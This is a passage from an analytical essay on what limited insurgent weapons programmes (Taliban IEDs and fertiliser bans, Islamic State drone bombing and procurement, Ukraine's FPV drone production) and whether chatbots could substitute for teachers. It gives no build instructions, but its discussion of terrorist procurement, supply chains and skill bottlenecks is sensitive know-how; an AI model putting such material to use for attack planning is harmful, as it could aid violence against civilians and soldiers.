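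The coalition tried to remove the skilled people. One Taliban source told researchers that the Haqqani network, a powerful part of the insurgency, lost almost 100 IED makers in 2013 and around 75 in 2014. Yet the national detonation rate did not collapse in those years. If the numbers are right, the network must have trained many makers, and it or other groups probably replaced many of those it lost. But the figures come from a single source and don't include the number of makers who remained, and the network fought in only part of the country.

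Money also helped. Sonin and Wright's *Rebel Capacity and Combat Tactics* compares areas whose land was more or less suitable for growing opium, a source of income for the Taliban. Farmers and insurgents don't choose the climate, so this is closer to an experiment than comparing rich and poor groups. Insurgents with more resources innovated more and were more effective against security forces. Sonin and Wright emphasise that resources paid for intelligence gathering, but the money could also have paid for parts or training. The result is hard to explain by instructions alone, unless the richer groups also had better instructions.

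### What each side paid

Shell thinks the IED succeeded because it was cheap. A $265 device could disable a $525,000 armoured vehicle. Even if insurgents needed four bombs per vehicle, they would spend $1,060, about one five-hundredth of the vehicle's cost. Shell adds that the bombs got cheaper during the wars while armour, jammers and detectors got more expensive.

This comparison makes the insurgents look better than it should, because it leaves out training, wages and the bomb-makers they lost. The armour was also meant to protect the people inside, and a disabled vehicle may have saved several lives. In Iraq, the number of IED attacks per casualty rose from five to 20, which Shell attributes to better protection. In Afghanistan, it fell from 14 to 11 in the years up to 2010. Coalition casualties later dropped, but Shell thinks this was mostly because Afghan forces took over the dangerous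 work. IED attacks on those forces rose by 124 per cent in 2012.

Cheap bombs also let a group experiment. If it can afford to lose several bombs for each success, it can try small changes and repeat the ones that work. It doesn't need a manual that anticipates the enemy's next countermeasure, as long as someone observes the results and tells the builders.

### The fertiliser bans

Most of the Taliban's explosives came from a common farm fertiliser made in Pakistan, so governments also tried to cut off the supply. The WTO's *Afghanistan #4 (v.2)* (2020) records a presidential decree of 21 January 2010 that banned importing, selling, using or storing such fertilisers in Afghanistan. Pakistan banned several types in large parts of the border region, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani fertilizer grows both Taliban bombs and Afghan crops*.

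Attacks did not fall after the decree. General Michael Barbero, who led the Pentagon's counter-IED organisation, told a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in December 2012 that IED events in Afghanistan had risen from 9,300 in 2009 to 16,800 in 2011, an increase of about 80 per cent, and were down 8 per cent in 2012 (*Terrorist Networks in Pakistan and the Proliferation of IEDs*, 2013). He said the banned fertiliser was still in roughly 60 per cent of the bombs used against coalition forces.

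Without the ban there might have been even more attacks, because the United States sent many more troops during the same period and the fighting spread. But the ban did not make the fertiliser scarce enough to stop the Taliban from using it widely. *Counterterrorism*, Charles Johnson's (2012) testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, explains that this was difficult because insurgents needed less than a tenth of one per cent of what the Pakistani factories could produce. Officials also inspected only a small percentage of the trucks crossing a border of about 1,500 miles. Troops seized almost 15 times as much bomb-making material in 2012 as in 2009, but the increase could reflect better searches or more smuggling.

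The share of examined bombs that used a second banned chemical, which Pakistani industry imported legally, rose from 13 to 23 per cent in a year. This looks like substitution, and a panel of experts had already agreed that insurgents could easily switch if the fertiliser became hard to get. But Barbero told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that insurgents also thought the second chemical worked better, so they might have switched without any ban.

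Because both materials kept coming across the border, the bans don't show whether knowledge or supplies limited the Taliban. The GAO also found that the US State Department had no comprehensive way to tell whether its counter-IED help to Pakistan was working.

A researcher in Islamabad told The Christian Science Monitor that Pakistan's ban had devastated farmers in the tribal areas, and farmers on both sides of the border said they needed the fertiliser to survive without growing opium. If some of them turned to opium, the bans may have helped fund the insurgents they were meant to weaken.

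## What the Islamic State's drone programme depended on

The Taliban had to make their explosives from farm supplies, but the Islamic State could buy drones that were ready to fly. Its drone programme therefore shows what knowledge and other resources a group still needs when a manufacturer has already solved the hardest technical problems.

### From filming to bombing

The group began using drones in 2014 to scout enemy positions and film propaganda, according to RANE's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017). It later used drone video to direct mortar fire. It first killed people with a drone in October 2016, when two Kurdish soldiers took a downed aircraft back to their base to inspect it and a bomb hidden inside exploded, killing them both.

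That trick could work only until other soldiers heard about it. But by January 2017 the group was dropping small munitions from drones, and it released a video showing nearly a dozen of these attacks. The video was propaganda, so it left out the misses and the drones soldiers shot down.

In Defense One's *The Drones of ISIS* (2017), an American military official said that coalition forces had seen about one drone a day around Mosul over the previous two months. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) dates the peak to spring 2017, when the Islamic State carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. In June, a soldier near Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, told French journalists that drones attacked his area 15 or 16 times a day. That would be about 450 attacks a month on one part of the front, so either the soldier exaggerated or the monthly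 totals missed many attacks.

The decline was just as fast. Hennigan (2017), in *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead*, reported that American-backed fighters had seen the group's drones only seven times in September 2017, after more than 60 sightings earlier in the year. The fall was probably real, but its size is uncertain because sightings depend partly on how many soldiers are close enough to see a drone, and the battle for Mosul had ended in July.

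The bombs killed relatively few people. Rassler cites military officials who put the number of deaths at more than a dozen, although a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was receiving at least ten people a day with injuries from drones. The drones did more to slow the army's advance. Chovil, an American infantry officer who was there helping the Iraqi forces, describes in *Air Superiority Under 2000 Feet* (2018) how drones held up Iraq's most elite ground unit for several days at the start of the assault on west Mosul.

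### The Mosul documents

The group had been planning its move to bombing since at least 2015, though the move looked sudden. Vera Mironova, a researcher embedded with an Iraqi military unit, obtained 21 of the group's drone documents from a building in Mosul. She analysed them with Don Rassler and Muhammad al-Ubaydi for the Combating Terrorism Center (2017). All appear to date from 2015. Eleven are equipment lists or purchase requests, six are receipts or purchase forms, two are permissions, and two are reports that pilots filled in after a flight.

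Of the 21 documents, 17 are about getting equipment or paying for it, and none of the four categories is for guides to building or flying a drone. The shopping lists are mostly ordinary hobby equipment, such as memory cards and spare propellers. In one of the other documents, a provincial governor asks the manufacturing committee to give the local aviation unit "whatever they need".

The most revealing documents are the flight reports, a standard four-page form on which pilots recorded the type of mission, who took part and where they flew. They also ticked off their equipment and tools, marked the mission as a success or a failure, and could add notes. The form listed six types of mission, including two types of attack, about a year before the group first killed anyone with a drone. The two completed reports describe training flights. They come from different provinces but have the same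 brigade's name at the top, which suggests that one organisation was collecting results from several places.

A checklist is codified knowledge, but it is useful mainly to readers who already have most of the skill, such as a trained pilot who needs a reminder to check a part before take-off. A beginner couldn't learn from it what to do when the wind picks up. The space for notes may have been more valuable, because pilots could use it to tell the workshops what had gone wrong. In the terms of RAND's study, the form could help a group distribute and store knowledge, but somebody still had to interpret it, perhaps by noticing that pilots in two provinces had reported the same fault.

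The documents don't show that anyone did this. Commanders may have wanted the forms mainly to check that pilots followed orders, just as receipts make it harder for buyers to steal. In that case, the group may have learned little from them.

The Combating Terrorism Center warns that these documents are probably a very small fraction of what the group wrote about drones, so there may have been manuals elsewhere. The purchase requests also don't include quadcopters, the small four-rotor drones that later dropped most of the bombs. The only aircraft purchases mentioned in the documents are of fixed-wing model aeroplanes. The documents are therefore good evidence of how the group ran its programme in 2015, but weaker evidence of what the bombing campaign needed in 2017.

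### Central standards and local workshops

Writing had a more technical role in the group's other weapons factories. In late 2016 investigators from Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones, followed Iraqi troops into eastern Mosul and examined the places where the group had made mortars and rockets. The organisation's *Standardisation and Quality Control in Islamic State's Military Production* put the output in the tens of thousands. According to the findings Rassler quotes, a central authority issued "precise technical guidelines", several factories contributed to each weapon, and inspectors approved the finished product. The factories regularly reported their output and its quality, so the central authority could forecast the materials it would need.

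Written instructions clearly mattered here, because factories can't make parts that fit together unless they all work to the same measurements. But the guidelines were useful partly because the group also had machine tools, experienced workers and inspectors who could reject bad work. A stranger who found the guidelines would have none of these.

Conflict Armament Research's *Inside Islamic State's improvised weapons factories in Fallujah* (2016) describes a workshop's written log. In April 2016 staff noted that they were making ten weapons for another province, so the workshop was filling outside orders as well as supplying local fighters. The last entry is from late May, around the time Iraqi forces began their operation to retake the city.

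Rassler thinks the group took a similar approach to drones, and cites the flight reports as evidence. But the group could use standard forms without standard aircraft, and the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, notes that its armed drones varied between provinces, unlike its more standardised weapons. Rassler also describes technicians who switched materials when their preferred ones ran short. So the drone programme seems to have had central paperwork and purchasing but a good deal of local improvisation. The improvisation may have helped, because workshops could try changes without waiting for the centre to approve a new design.

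The group also learned from people directly. MEMRI's *A Decade of Jihadi Organizations' Use of Drones* (2017) describes a propaganda video in which fighters take a class on arming drones. Rassler reports that the group asked engineers and scientists for technical help through online chat channels. *Operation Marksburg*, an article about the prosecution of a supporter named Zahab, discusses similarities between his private research and the weapons the group made. His work may have reached the group, but the similarities don't prove that it did.

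### How the group bought its drones

Rassler counts at least 16 companies in at least seven countries that sold drones or related equipment to the group's buyers. Records from an American terrorism case show that nine of them, in the United States and Canada, sold to a network that two Bangladeshi brothers ran through front companies. Conflict Armament Research traced nine captured drones to the other seven, which were retailers in five other countries.

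No seller appears in both sets. The group may have had several purchasing networks, or it may have changed sellers over time. But the two sets cover different kinds of goods. Investigators believe the brothers' purchases in 2014 and 2015 were for a project to counter American drones, so most of the 16 companies may have had no connection to the bombing campaign. The nine captured drones are more relevant, though they are a tiny sample of the fleet.

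Conflict Armament Research's *Procurement Networks Behind Islamic State Improvised Weapon Programmes* (2020) found that large orders of chemicals went through a few family-linked traders in southern Turkey, near crossings into Islamic State territory, while finished drones came from ordinary shops scattered across many countries. The investigators found no evidence that the traders knew whom they were supplying. Police could have interrupted the supply of several chemicals at once by finding the right traders, but no similarly small group of shops supplied the drones.

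Deliveries were also fast. Troops recovered weapons with components that had left factories in Europe and Asia as little as six months earlier. The group therefore depended on trade with neighbouring countries, in addition to using what it had looted in 2014.

### Know-how inside the product

A modern quadcopter uses sensors and software to stay level and hold its position, so its owner, like the buyer of a PCR machine, doesn't need the skill the machine replaces. Chovil writes that a 20-year-old with no military experience could easily buy such a drone online. In Chovil's view, an uneducated man with one and a phone could come close to the effectiveness of a soldier trained to direct artillery.

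Chovil saw what the drones achieved, but not how long their pilots had trained. The flight reports and the filmed class suggest the group thought training was worthwhile, and American aircraft later bombed what officials described as its pilot schools. The product automated most of the flying but, as with the bread-making machine, people still had to do the rest, such as choosing targets, coordinating with mortar crews and repairing damage.

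The group had much less success with a project that needed more of its own know-how. Conflict Armament Research found that in August 2015 one of the group's buyers purchased plans for a large aircraft engine from a company that served advanced hobbyists. Two years later, a clearance team in Mosul found a complete engine of the same general type. It was sooty inside but showed little sign of intense heat outside, so technicians may have tried and failed to start it. The investigators found no evidence that the group ever fielded an aircraft large enough to use it.

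The comparison is nearly direct, because the same organisation worked on both projects in the same city. The group put finished drones into mass use, but the engine apparently never flew. This doesn't prove that the technicians lacked practice. The engine differed from the purchased plans, so they may have been following another design. Building it was also much harder than modifying a working drone, and they may have run out of time before the city fell.

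A group that obtains finished drones does not have to learn how to build them, just as Iraqi militias did not have to learn how to build the penetrators that Iran sent them. A manual on modifying drones would help someone who already had a drone, but it would not replace the software inside it.

Unlike the author of a manual, a manufacturer can also keep some control over the knowledge built into its products. In 2017 a leading drone maker used software to stop its aircraft from flying over large parts of Iraq and Syria. Rassler doubts the restriction was foolproof, and it did not affect aircraft the Islamic State had built itself.

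### Why the attacks declined

By September 2017 the group had lost territory, staff and equipment, and its enemies had better defences. The dates below, which come from Rassler, Defense One, Chovil and Hennigan, help to tell these explanations apart.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | A strike kills Siful Haque Sujan, one of the two brothers who ran the purchasing network |
| January 2017 | Coalition aircraft begin daily strikes on drones, launch sites or workshops |
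| Early 2017 | Jamming equipment helps Iraqi troops advance in west Mosul |
| Spring 2017 | Drone bombings reach their peak, and a manufacturer restricts flights over Iraq and Syria |
| July 2017 | Iraqi forces finish retaking Mosul |
| Summer 2017 | Strikes kill eight drone commanders and destroy depots, workshops and pilot schools |
| September 2017 | Sightings fall to seven for the month, and police arrest Sujan's brother and other suspected suppliers |

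The arrests of suspected suppliers on 22 and 23 September can't explain the decline, because sightings had already fallen by then. Sujan's death can't explain it either, because the bombing campaign started after he died and grew for months. Spanish police said his brother kept using the same commercial contacts, so the group could evidently replace at least one important buyer.

A shortage of drones could still have contributed. The manufacturer's restrictions began only months before the collapse, but deliveries must have become harder as the group lost ground. The traders in southern Turkey were useful partly because the group held land across the border. Conflict Armament Research stresses that the supply chains it studied did not rely on territorial control, which is true of the buying but less so of the delivery. If supply was the main problem, controls on finished products could do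 a lot to limit groups that can't build their own, though a supporter in a country where shops sell drones would not face the same shortage.

Better defences worked immediately in some places. Chovil writes that the jamming equipment broke the deadlock in west Mosul the day after advisers mounted it on a truck. But it protected only the area around one advancing force, and drones were still bombing soldiers near Raqqa in June. Soldiers would still have seen and reported drones whose flights failed because of jamming, so the fall in sightings suggests that fewer drones were taking off, although some pilots may have given up because so many flights failed. If defences were decisive, drone attacks would remain dangerous to people without them, just as older roadside bombs could still kill Afghan police in pickup trucks.

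The effect of losing skilled people is harder to judge, because the summer strikes hit commanders, workshops and schools together. American officials told Hennigan that the strikes had hobbled the programme, but they had a reason to credit their own campaign. The attacks also peaked after daily strikes began in January. The later strikes may have worked better because they killed experienced commanders, which would support the view that practical experience was the bottleneck. Or the group may no longer have had anywhere safe to rebuild.

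Lost territory is the explanation that best fits the timing. Rassler calls the group's control of cities a critical factor because it provided factories, equipment and room to work. AFP's *Iraqi gains reveal huge scale of Daesh arms industry* (2016) reports that the group had turned a whole street into a production line for car bombs, which no hidden cell could do. *On the Horizon* (2025), an article on terrorists' use of drones, says the deserts and cities under the group's control gave it space to experiment with little opposition. Losing that space made everything else harder to replace.

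But losing territory also reduced the group's need for drones. Small drones have a range of only a few kilometres and, as Chovil notes, are most useful in dense cities. The group no longer had a city to defend, so part of the decline in drone use may reflect a different kind of war rather than a loss of ability.

In MEMRI's *Iraqi Security Source* (2018), an unnamed official said that retreating Islamic State fighters had taken some of their drones into the desert, where the group had dozens of bases. If that is right, the group still had aircraft and probably some people who could fly them, so a simple lack of hardware or instructions would not easily explain why its drone programme never returned to the scale of 2017. However, this is a single anonymous claim, and the same official predicted that drones would replace suicide bombers.

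The method was not secret. Iraqi forces, who could learn the basic idea by watching the drones overhead, had copied it by April 2017. That October, police in Mexico arrested four men who had a drone armed with an explosive. According to *On the Horizon*, many armed groups adopted similar methods between 2018 and 2024, while others lagged because they lacked resources. GNET judges that the guides now circulating among the Islamic State's supporters make drone attacks easier to attempt but are not enough on their own to prepare a reader. Hamas in Gaza and Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham in north-western Syria were among the groups that later used armed drones extensively. Both controlled territory and reportedly had foreign help.

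## What Ukraine's drone workshops depended on

The Islamic State bought its quadcopters ready to fly, but Ukrainians build most of their own drones and can teach each other openly. Anyone can take a free course on assembling an FPV drone, ask the instructors questions and order the parts legally. If a lack of instructions were the main constraint on weapons makers, little should have limited how many drones Ukraine built, or how effective they were, once such courses existed.

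### Learning to build a drone at home

One such course is People's FPV, a two-week online programme that the volunteer project Victory Drones set up with a Ukrainian drone manufacturer. According to Militarnyi's *DIY Drones for Defense*, participants can ask questions at live lectures and get videos, written materials and a list of parts. The teaching is free, but participants buy their own parts.

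Ukrinform's *Fedorov calls on Ukrainians to assemble FPV drones at home* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, urged Ukrainians to join the project and said they could also consult a community of engineers. Participants send each finished drone to the project's instructors, who check the assembly and test whether the drone can carry weight. Drones that pass go to the army.

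Fedorov said that participants had handed over 100 drones so far. More than 80 per cent had reached the instructors in good working order, and the rest needed some finishing. That is impressive for people working at home after a short course, although he didn't say how many already knew about electronics. More importantly, he didn't say how many people had enrolled. Suppose each participant built one drone. If 100 people enrolled, more than 80 per cent of them succeeded without further help. If 400 enrolled and 300 gave up, only about 20 per cent did.

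People's FPV suggests that people can learn to assemble a drone without working beside an experienced builder. But lecturers answered the participants' questions, and an expert examined the result and could catch mistakes before anyone relied on it. Collins's physicists got similar help when a phone call settled a doubt that a detailed article had left. The project had no comparison group that worked from the videos and parts list alone, so its results don't show how much the lecturers and inspectors added.

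The course also covered only assembling and configuring the aircraft, so participants presumably left arming it to the army.

### From thousands to millions

No organisation has published a consistent count of Ukraine's FPV production. The 2022 figure below comes from Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues at the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence think tank. The 2023 figure comes from *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a paper for the British think tank RUSI. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, which took the 2024 figure from a statement by President Volodymyr Zelensky. For 2026, *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) gives a forecast from July, and Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gives a higher estimate from November in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9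 мільйонів FPV-дронів*.

| Year | FPV drones made in Ukraine |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Several thousand |
| 2023 | About 600,000 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million |
| 2025 | Nearly 3 million |
| 2026 | 6 to 7 million (July forecast) or 8 to 9 million (November estimate) |

The Institute for the Study of War dates the 2024 figure to 2025, but Zelensky was speaking in February 2025 and almost certainly meant 2024.

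Some larger figures include other kinds of drone. In July 2026 Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and planned to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, is misleading. The ministry said that deliveries to its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, which is a rise of about 270 per cent in deliveries rather than production. Wartime officials have reasons to give high figures, but even the July forecast implies that FPV output at least doubled in a year.

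People building drones at home contributed very little to this growth. The 100 drones Fedorov mentioned equal about 0.02 per cent of the FPVs Ukraine assembled in 2023. He presented home assembly as something people could do while companies were building up production. AIN.Capital (2024) reports that some Ukrainians criticised the government for passing its job to ordinary citizens.

Companies account for most of the increase. The Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* estimates that Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers in 2022, 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024. Knowing how to assemble drones evidently became common quickly, because hundreds of new firms could hardly have started production in two years if only a few people had known how.

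But a lot of money arrived at the same time. In 2023 parliament removed import duties and value added tax on drones and finished parts. Cities could also pass on 10 to 100 per cent of the income tax they collected to military units registered there, which used it to buy drones directly from manufacturers. The government ended that arrangement around the start of 2024 by redirecting the tax to the central budget. Since the know-how, the tax breaks and the orders all grew together, the boom alone doesn't show which of them mattered most.

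By 2025 money seems to have been the tighter limit. Savchii and colleagues report that manufacturers could have made up to 10 million drones of all types a year with enough orders. Firms that want orders may exaggerate their capacity, but output rose sharply when the state bought more in 2026. The defence ministry credited support from foreign partners as well as the growth of Ukrainian industry.

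Russian attacks were another obstacle. In *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025), one manufacturer called continued strikes the biggest barrier to expanding production inside the country. The company had just launched a joint venture in Germany, so it had a reason to stress the danger at home. It also said its Ukrainian capacity had grown 9.5 times that year, so the strikes had not stopped it from expanding.

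### Ukrainian assembly and Chinese parts

A drone "made in Ukraine" may only have been assembled there. According to the Snake Island Institute, the defence ministry said that Ukrainians had assembled 95 per cent of the drones it supplied in 2024. In the first five months of that year, almost 89 per cent of imported drone parts, by value, came from China.

China's recorded share has since fallen, to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 28 per cent in the first eight months of 2026. The latest figure comes from ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026), which warns that many parts recorded as European were very likely made in China and shipped through Europe. In the Snake Island Institute's 2025 survey, 29 of 30 manufacturers still imported parts from China. Hood, in *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China*, treats a waiver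 of European Union procurement rules as further evidence that Ukraine can't yet do without Chinese parts.

The customs data probably also miss many parts. They put imports of drone components in 2024 at about $135 million. Spread over 2.2 million FPVs, that is only about $62 each, with nothing left for other kinds of drone. Even a cheap FPV costs several hundred dollars. Importers may have declared many parts under other categories because the same goods have civilian uses, in which case the Chinese percentages cover only some of the trade.

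Individual companies have become less dependent on imports. The manufacturer that helped set up People's FPV told ABC News that it had relied on China for nearly 90 per cent of its components three years earlier, and that 70 to 80 per cent were now Ukrainian. But a Ukrainian component can still contain foreign materials. Ukraine assembles batteries, for example, but has to import the cells.

One reason for this dependence is that complex components take more than knowledge to make. Savchii and colleagues find that Ukraine's market share falls as components become more complex and require more expertise. Frames are fairly easy to make, whereas electronics and optical parts need specialised equipment, experienced engineers and a lot of investment.

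Producing a part cheaply in large numbers takes more than knowing how to make one. Tollast notes that a dedicated hobbyist can build a drone motor by hand. The head of an American drone company told Tollast that the difficult part was making 10,000 identical motors, testing them and keeping the cost down, which Chinese manufacturers had spent 30 years learning to do. Much of that knowledge is in how factories are organised and in their workers' habits, so a manual on motors would not supply it.

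Prices also discourage local production. Chinese companies can make some electronics for roughly half what Ukrainian ones would charge. The 2023 tax exemption widened the gap because it covered finished components but not their raw materials. A Ukrainian firm that knew how to make a part could therefore still lose money making it.

### What China's export controls did

The first disruption came in April 2022, when a leading Chinese manufacturer stopped selling drones to both Ukraine and Russia. By mid-2022, Ukrainian volunteers were paying about $2,900 for a popular model that had initially cost about $2,600.

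The Chinese government then introduced its own export controls. It restricted some larger drones in June 2023, required licences for a range of drone equipment that September, and extended the controls to many ordinary FPV components in September 2024. The Snake Island Institute reports that some components had tripled in price by February 2024 and that Chinese suppliers were asking at least double for many items by mid-2025.

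Delays were often a bigger problem than prices. Twelve of the 30 manufacturers in the institute's survey reported late deliveries from China, and seven reported trouble with customs or shipping restrictions. One executive said buying through other countries added only 1 or 2 per cent to the price but took longer. Both this account and the reports of tripled prices could be true, because suppliers may have raised their prices before any intermediary added a fee.

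The survey is less useful for comparing supplies with skills. Its question covered "logistical or production challenges", and 11 firms named the high cost of components. A firm that couldn't find good engineers would probably have had to answer "other". Thirty firms are also a small sample of an industry with hundreds, and manufacturers hoping for state help have an incentive to report supply problems.

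Some shortages came from Russian competition. In the first half of 2024, China's direct drone shipments to Russia were worth 72 times its direct sales to Ukraine, according to Tollast. One Ukrainian manufacturer was negotiating for the whole output of a Chinese factory, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russian buyers bought the factory. Another manufacturer found motors easier to get after a Russian customer took over a supplier's production lines and no longer needed to place orders. So a part could become scarce or plentiful without any change in the export rules.

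Ukraine's output kept growing despite the controls, much as the Taliban kept building bombs after the fertiliser bans. The controls may still have slowed that growth. Ukraine had hoped to buy 4.5 million FPVs in 2025 but made only about three million, though a lack of money or damage from Russian strikes could also explain the gap.

Losing Chinese parts altogether would do much more damage. An executive at a large Ukrainian manufacturer told ABC News that switching entirely to Western alternatives could raise costs by as much as 60 per cent and cut production by a similar amount. If a 60 per cent cut applied to the whole industry, a forecast of 6 to 7 million FPVs would fall to 2.4 to 2.8 million. This is one executive's guess, but another assembly course could hardly change output by as much.

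Builders responded to shortages partly by changing their designs. Tollast describes Ukrainian drones as modular, meaning that builders can replace one component without redesigning the whole aircraft. Builders who know which parts are interchangeable can therefore work around a shortage.

Some units also adopted drones that a pilot controls through a long cable, which radio jammers can't affect. The Snake Island Institute lists this among the industry's responses to tighter supplies, though jamming alone would have been reason enough. But the cable roughly doubled the cost of a drone and was hard to get. Russian buyers sometimes outbid Ukrainians for it after a seller had accepted the Ukrainian offer. These drones are also said to be harder to fly, so they increased the need for skilled pilots.

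### Learning to fly

Flying an FPV drone well takes longer to learn than building one. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak army officer, describes six months as a volunteer on an FPV team in eastern Ukraine in 2024 and 2025. Jajcay writes that the standard pilot course lasts about five weeks and that its graduates still need practice at the front. Becoming highly proficient can take months. Most of the pilots Jajcay met had skipped the course and learned on the job.

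Chovil was more optimistic about untrained pilots, but was writing about quadcopters, which largely stabilise themselves. FPV drones come from racing and aerobatics, where pilots want speed and agility and are willing to practise. These drones can't really hover, and the cheap versions in Ukraine have no navigation aids.

Jajcay kept a record of the team's flights:

| Result | Share of flights |
|---|---|
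| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | At least 3% |
| Lost to unannounced jamming by the team's own side | About 3% |
| Everything else | Up to about 10% |

The last row is what remains if the other categories don't overlap. It includes dead batteries, obstacles and pilots' mistakes, so pilot error alone probably explains fewer than one flight in ten. Enemy jamming was at least three times as common. Skill may matter more than this suggests, because a better pilot can sometimes complete an attack after losing the signal. Some of the losses to jamming were also the commanders' fault, because they occasionally insisted on a flight when enemy jammers were almost certainly working near the target.

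The success rate drops to between 20 and 30 per cent if the total includes missions that the team had to decline because of weather, technical problems or interference. The team must therefore have turned down roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests.

About a quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented them from taking off, while fewer than 20 per cent of the first home-built drones needed finishing when they reached the instructors. The checks differed, and the army's drones had travelled to the front, so this doesn't show that amateurs built better drones, only that buying from established producers didn't guarantee reliability.

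A hit did not always achieve much either. The team flew the great majority of its missions against targets that another weapon, usually a cheaper one, had already struck. Fewer than 10% of missions succeeded at something that required an FPV drone. These figures come from one team on a heavily contested part of the front, and Jajcay doesn't say how many flights they cover.

Tollast gives a typical success rate of 30 per cent, but one of the two sources for it is Jajcay's article, so it isn't independent confirmation. An executive Tollast interviewed said success also depended on tactics, weather and training, and Tollast adds that poorly trained pilots can do far worse.

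The official count of strikes doesn't provide a hit rate. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, reports that Ukrainian forces recorded 819,737 drone strikes on video in 2025. Dividing that by the nearly three million FPVs made that year gives about 27 per cent, which looks close to the other estimates. But the count includes strikes by other kinds of drone, some of which can attack many times, and not every FPV made in 2025 flew that year.

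Better coordination would have helped Jajcay's team without any change to the drones or the pilots. Up to a dozen teams competed for a handful of radio frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for one. Ukrainian jammers could ground the team for several hours. Infantry with portable jammers often switched them on when they heard any drone, without checking whose it was. Building more drones would have increased the competition for frequencies.

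### Changing drones near the front

Jamming also forces Ukrainians to keep changing their drones. Savchii and colleagues say that workshops inside military units replace components, test alternatives and adapt every week to Russian electronic warfare. Tollast cites an account in which users modified the software of one Chinese manufacturer's drones 40 times in two years, or about once every two and a half weeks. A manual written in January could be several important changes out of date by March. No one has documented changes nearly this frequent in the Taliban's bombs.

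Workshops can keep up because they hear quickly from the people using their drones. When brigades had their own money, they bought directly from small producers and could tell them what had failed. An analyst in Kyiv told ABC News that Ukrainian companies can redesign their own drones and parts within days, but that the same changes can take months through foreign suppliers. Early in the war, Western manufacturers often worked less closely with Ukrainian operators, and Tollast reports that their updates could take months to arrive.

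These workshops need both information and spare parts. If one runs out of components while testing a change, its engineers may know what to try next but be unable to try it. Local suppliers therefore help Ukraine learn faster, as well as making it less dependent on China.

Relying on many small producers also has a disadvantage. Jajcay writes that a single unit often gets drones from many organisations that each build them differently. He thinks common standards and better quality control would make the drones more reliable. The Islamic State's mortar factories had central guidelines and inspectors for this reason. But a workshop that has to wait for central approval can't easily change a design every week, so Ukraine may have accepted more faulty drones in return for faster adaptation.

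Software may eventually reduce the need for practice. Tollast reports that drones with automatic navigation are easier to operate, but that only a small percentage of those in use can lock on to a target by themselves. Kryzhanivska describes a Ukrainian hobbyist who, with no team or budget, built two AI models that recognise targets in FPV footage, using free tools and a lot of self-study. Written material probably helps more with this kind of work, because a programmer can test a model on recorded video and see the mistakes immediately. Recognising a target in a video is still only one part of guiding a drone to it.

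### What would and wouldn't help an insurgent group

Insurgents could copy the teaching more easily than the conditions that made it useful. A hidden group can't send its drones to a national team of inspectors, advertise for engineers or import parts in bulk without attracting attention. It also has to obtain its own explosives. Ukrainian pilots can learn on the job partly because the state and its donors replace the drones they crash. A small group may be unable to easily replace a drone it crashes, and each practice flight may reveal the group's location.

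Feedback would also be slower. Ukrainian forces record hundreds of thousands of strikes a year, so a workshop can soon find out whether a change has helped. A group that attacks once every few months has few results to learn from, and it may not know whether a failure came from the drone, the pilot or the enemy.

Insurgents, however, need far fewer drones. A group that wants a few dozen does not have to buy 100,000 motors a month, and it could probably afford to pay triple. Many possible targets also have no jammers, and jamming was the largest cause of failure on Jajcay's team. Ukraine's experience therefore probably overstates how hard it is to get supplies for a small attack and understates how hard it is to get practice.

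Russia has already copied much of what Ukraine did. Tollast writes that Russia followed Ukraine in designing drones it could adapt quickly, and the Institute for the Study of War estimates that Russia made about two million FPVs in 2025. But Russia has a state budget, large factories and better access to Chinese parts, so its success is weak evidence of what an armed group could manage.

Drone use by armed groups elsewhere is harder to attribute to Ukraine's example. *On the Horizon* shows that armed drones were already spreading among such groups before Ukraine's FPV workshops existed. A group that starts using FPVs today could have learned from Ukrainian videos, an older drone programme or hobby drone racing.

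People can also take their experience out of Ukraine. Jajcay went home after six months and used what he had learned there to advise NATO countries against buying FPVs. Another returning volunteer could train an armed group, as some of the foreign fighters Hegghammer studied brought skills back from earlier wars.

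## Whether a chatbot supplies what a manual lacks

Every reader of a manual gets the same words, and a reader who gets stuck can only reread them. A chatbot can answer the reader's own question, suggest why something failed, and translate or simplify a passage. Teachers do these things too, so a chatbot may partly replace a teacher. If it does, the long record of people failing with manuals is a poor guide to how people with chatbots will do.

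Collins's laser builders suggest how far a chatbot could help. A good one might have settled the doubt that made American physicists phone an article's authors. But the group that struggled to machine its electrodes more precisely than necessary might never have thought to ask whether that was needed. A teacher in the workshop would have seen them struggling and told them it wasn't.

| | Manual | Chatbot | Teacher in the room |
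|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a new question | No | Yes, but may be wrong | Yes, within the teacher's experience |
| Translates or simplifies | No | Yes | Only into languages the teacher speaks |
| Finds the cause of a fault | Only if the author foresaw it | From what the learner describes or photographs | By looking at the work and handling it |
| Notices a mistake the learner has missed | No | Rarely | Often |
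| Brings tools, money or introductions | No | No | Sometimes |
| Helps thousands of learners at once | Yes | Yes, unless the company refuses or closes the account | No |

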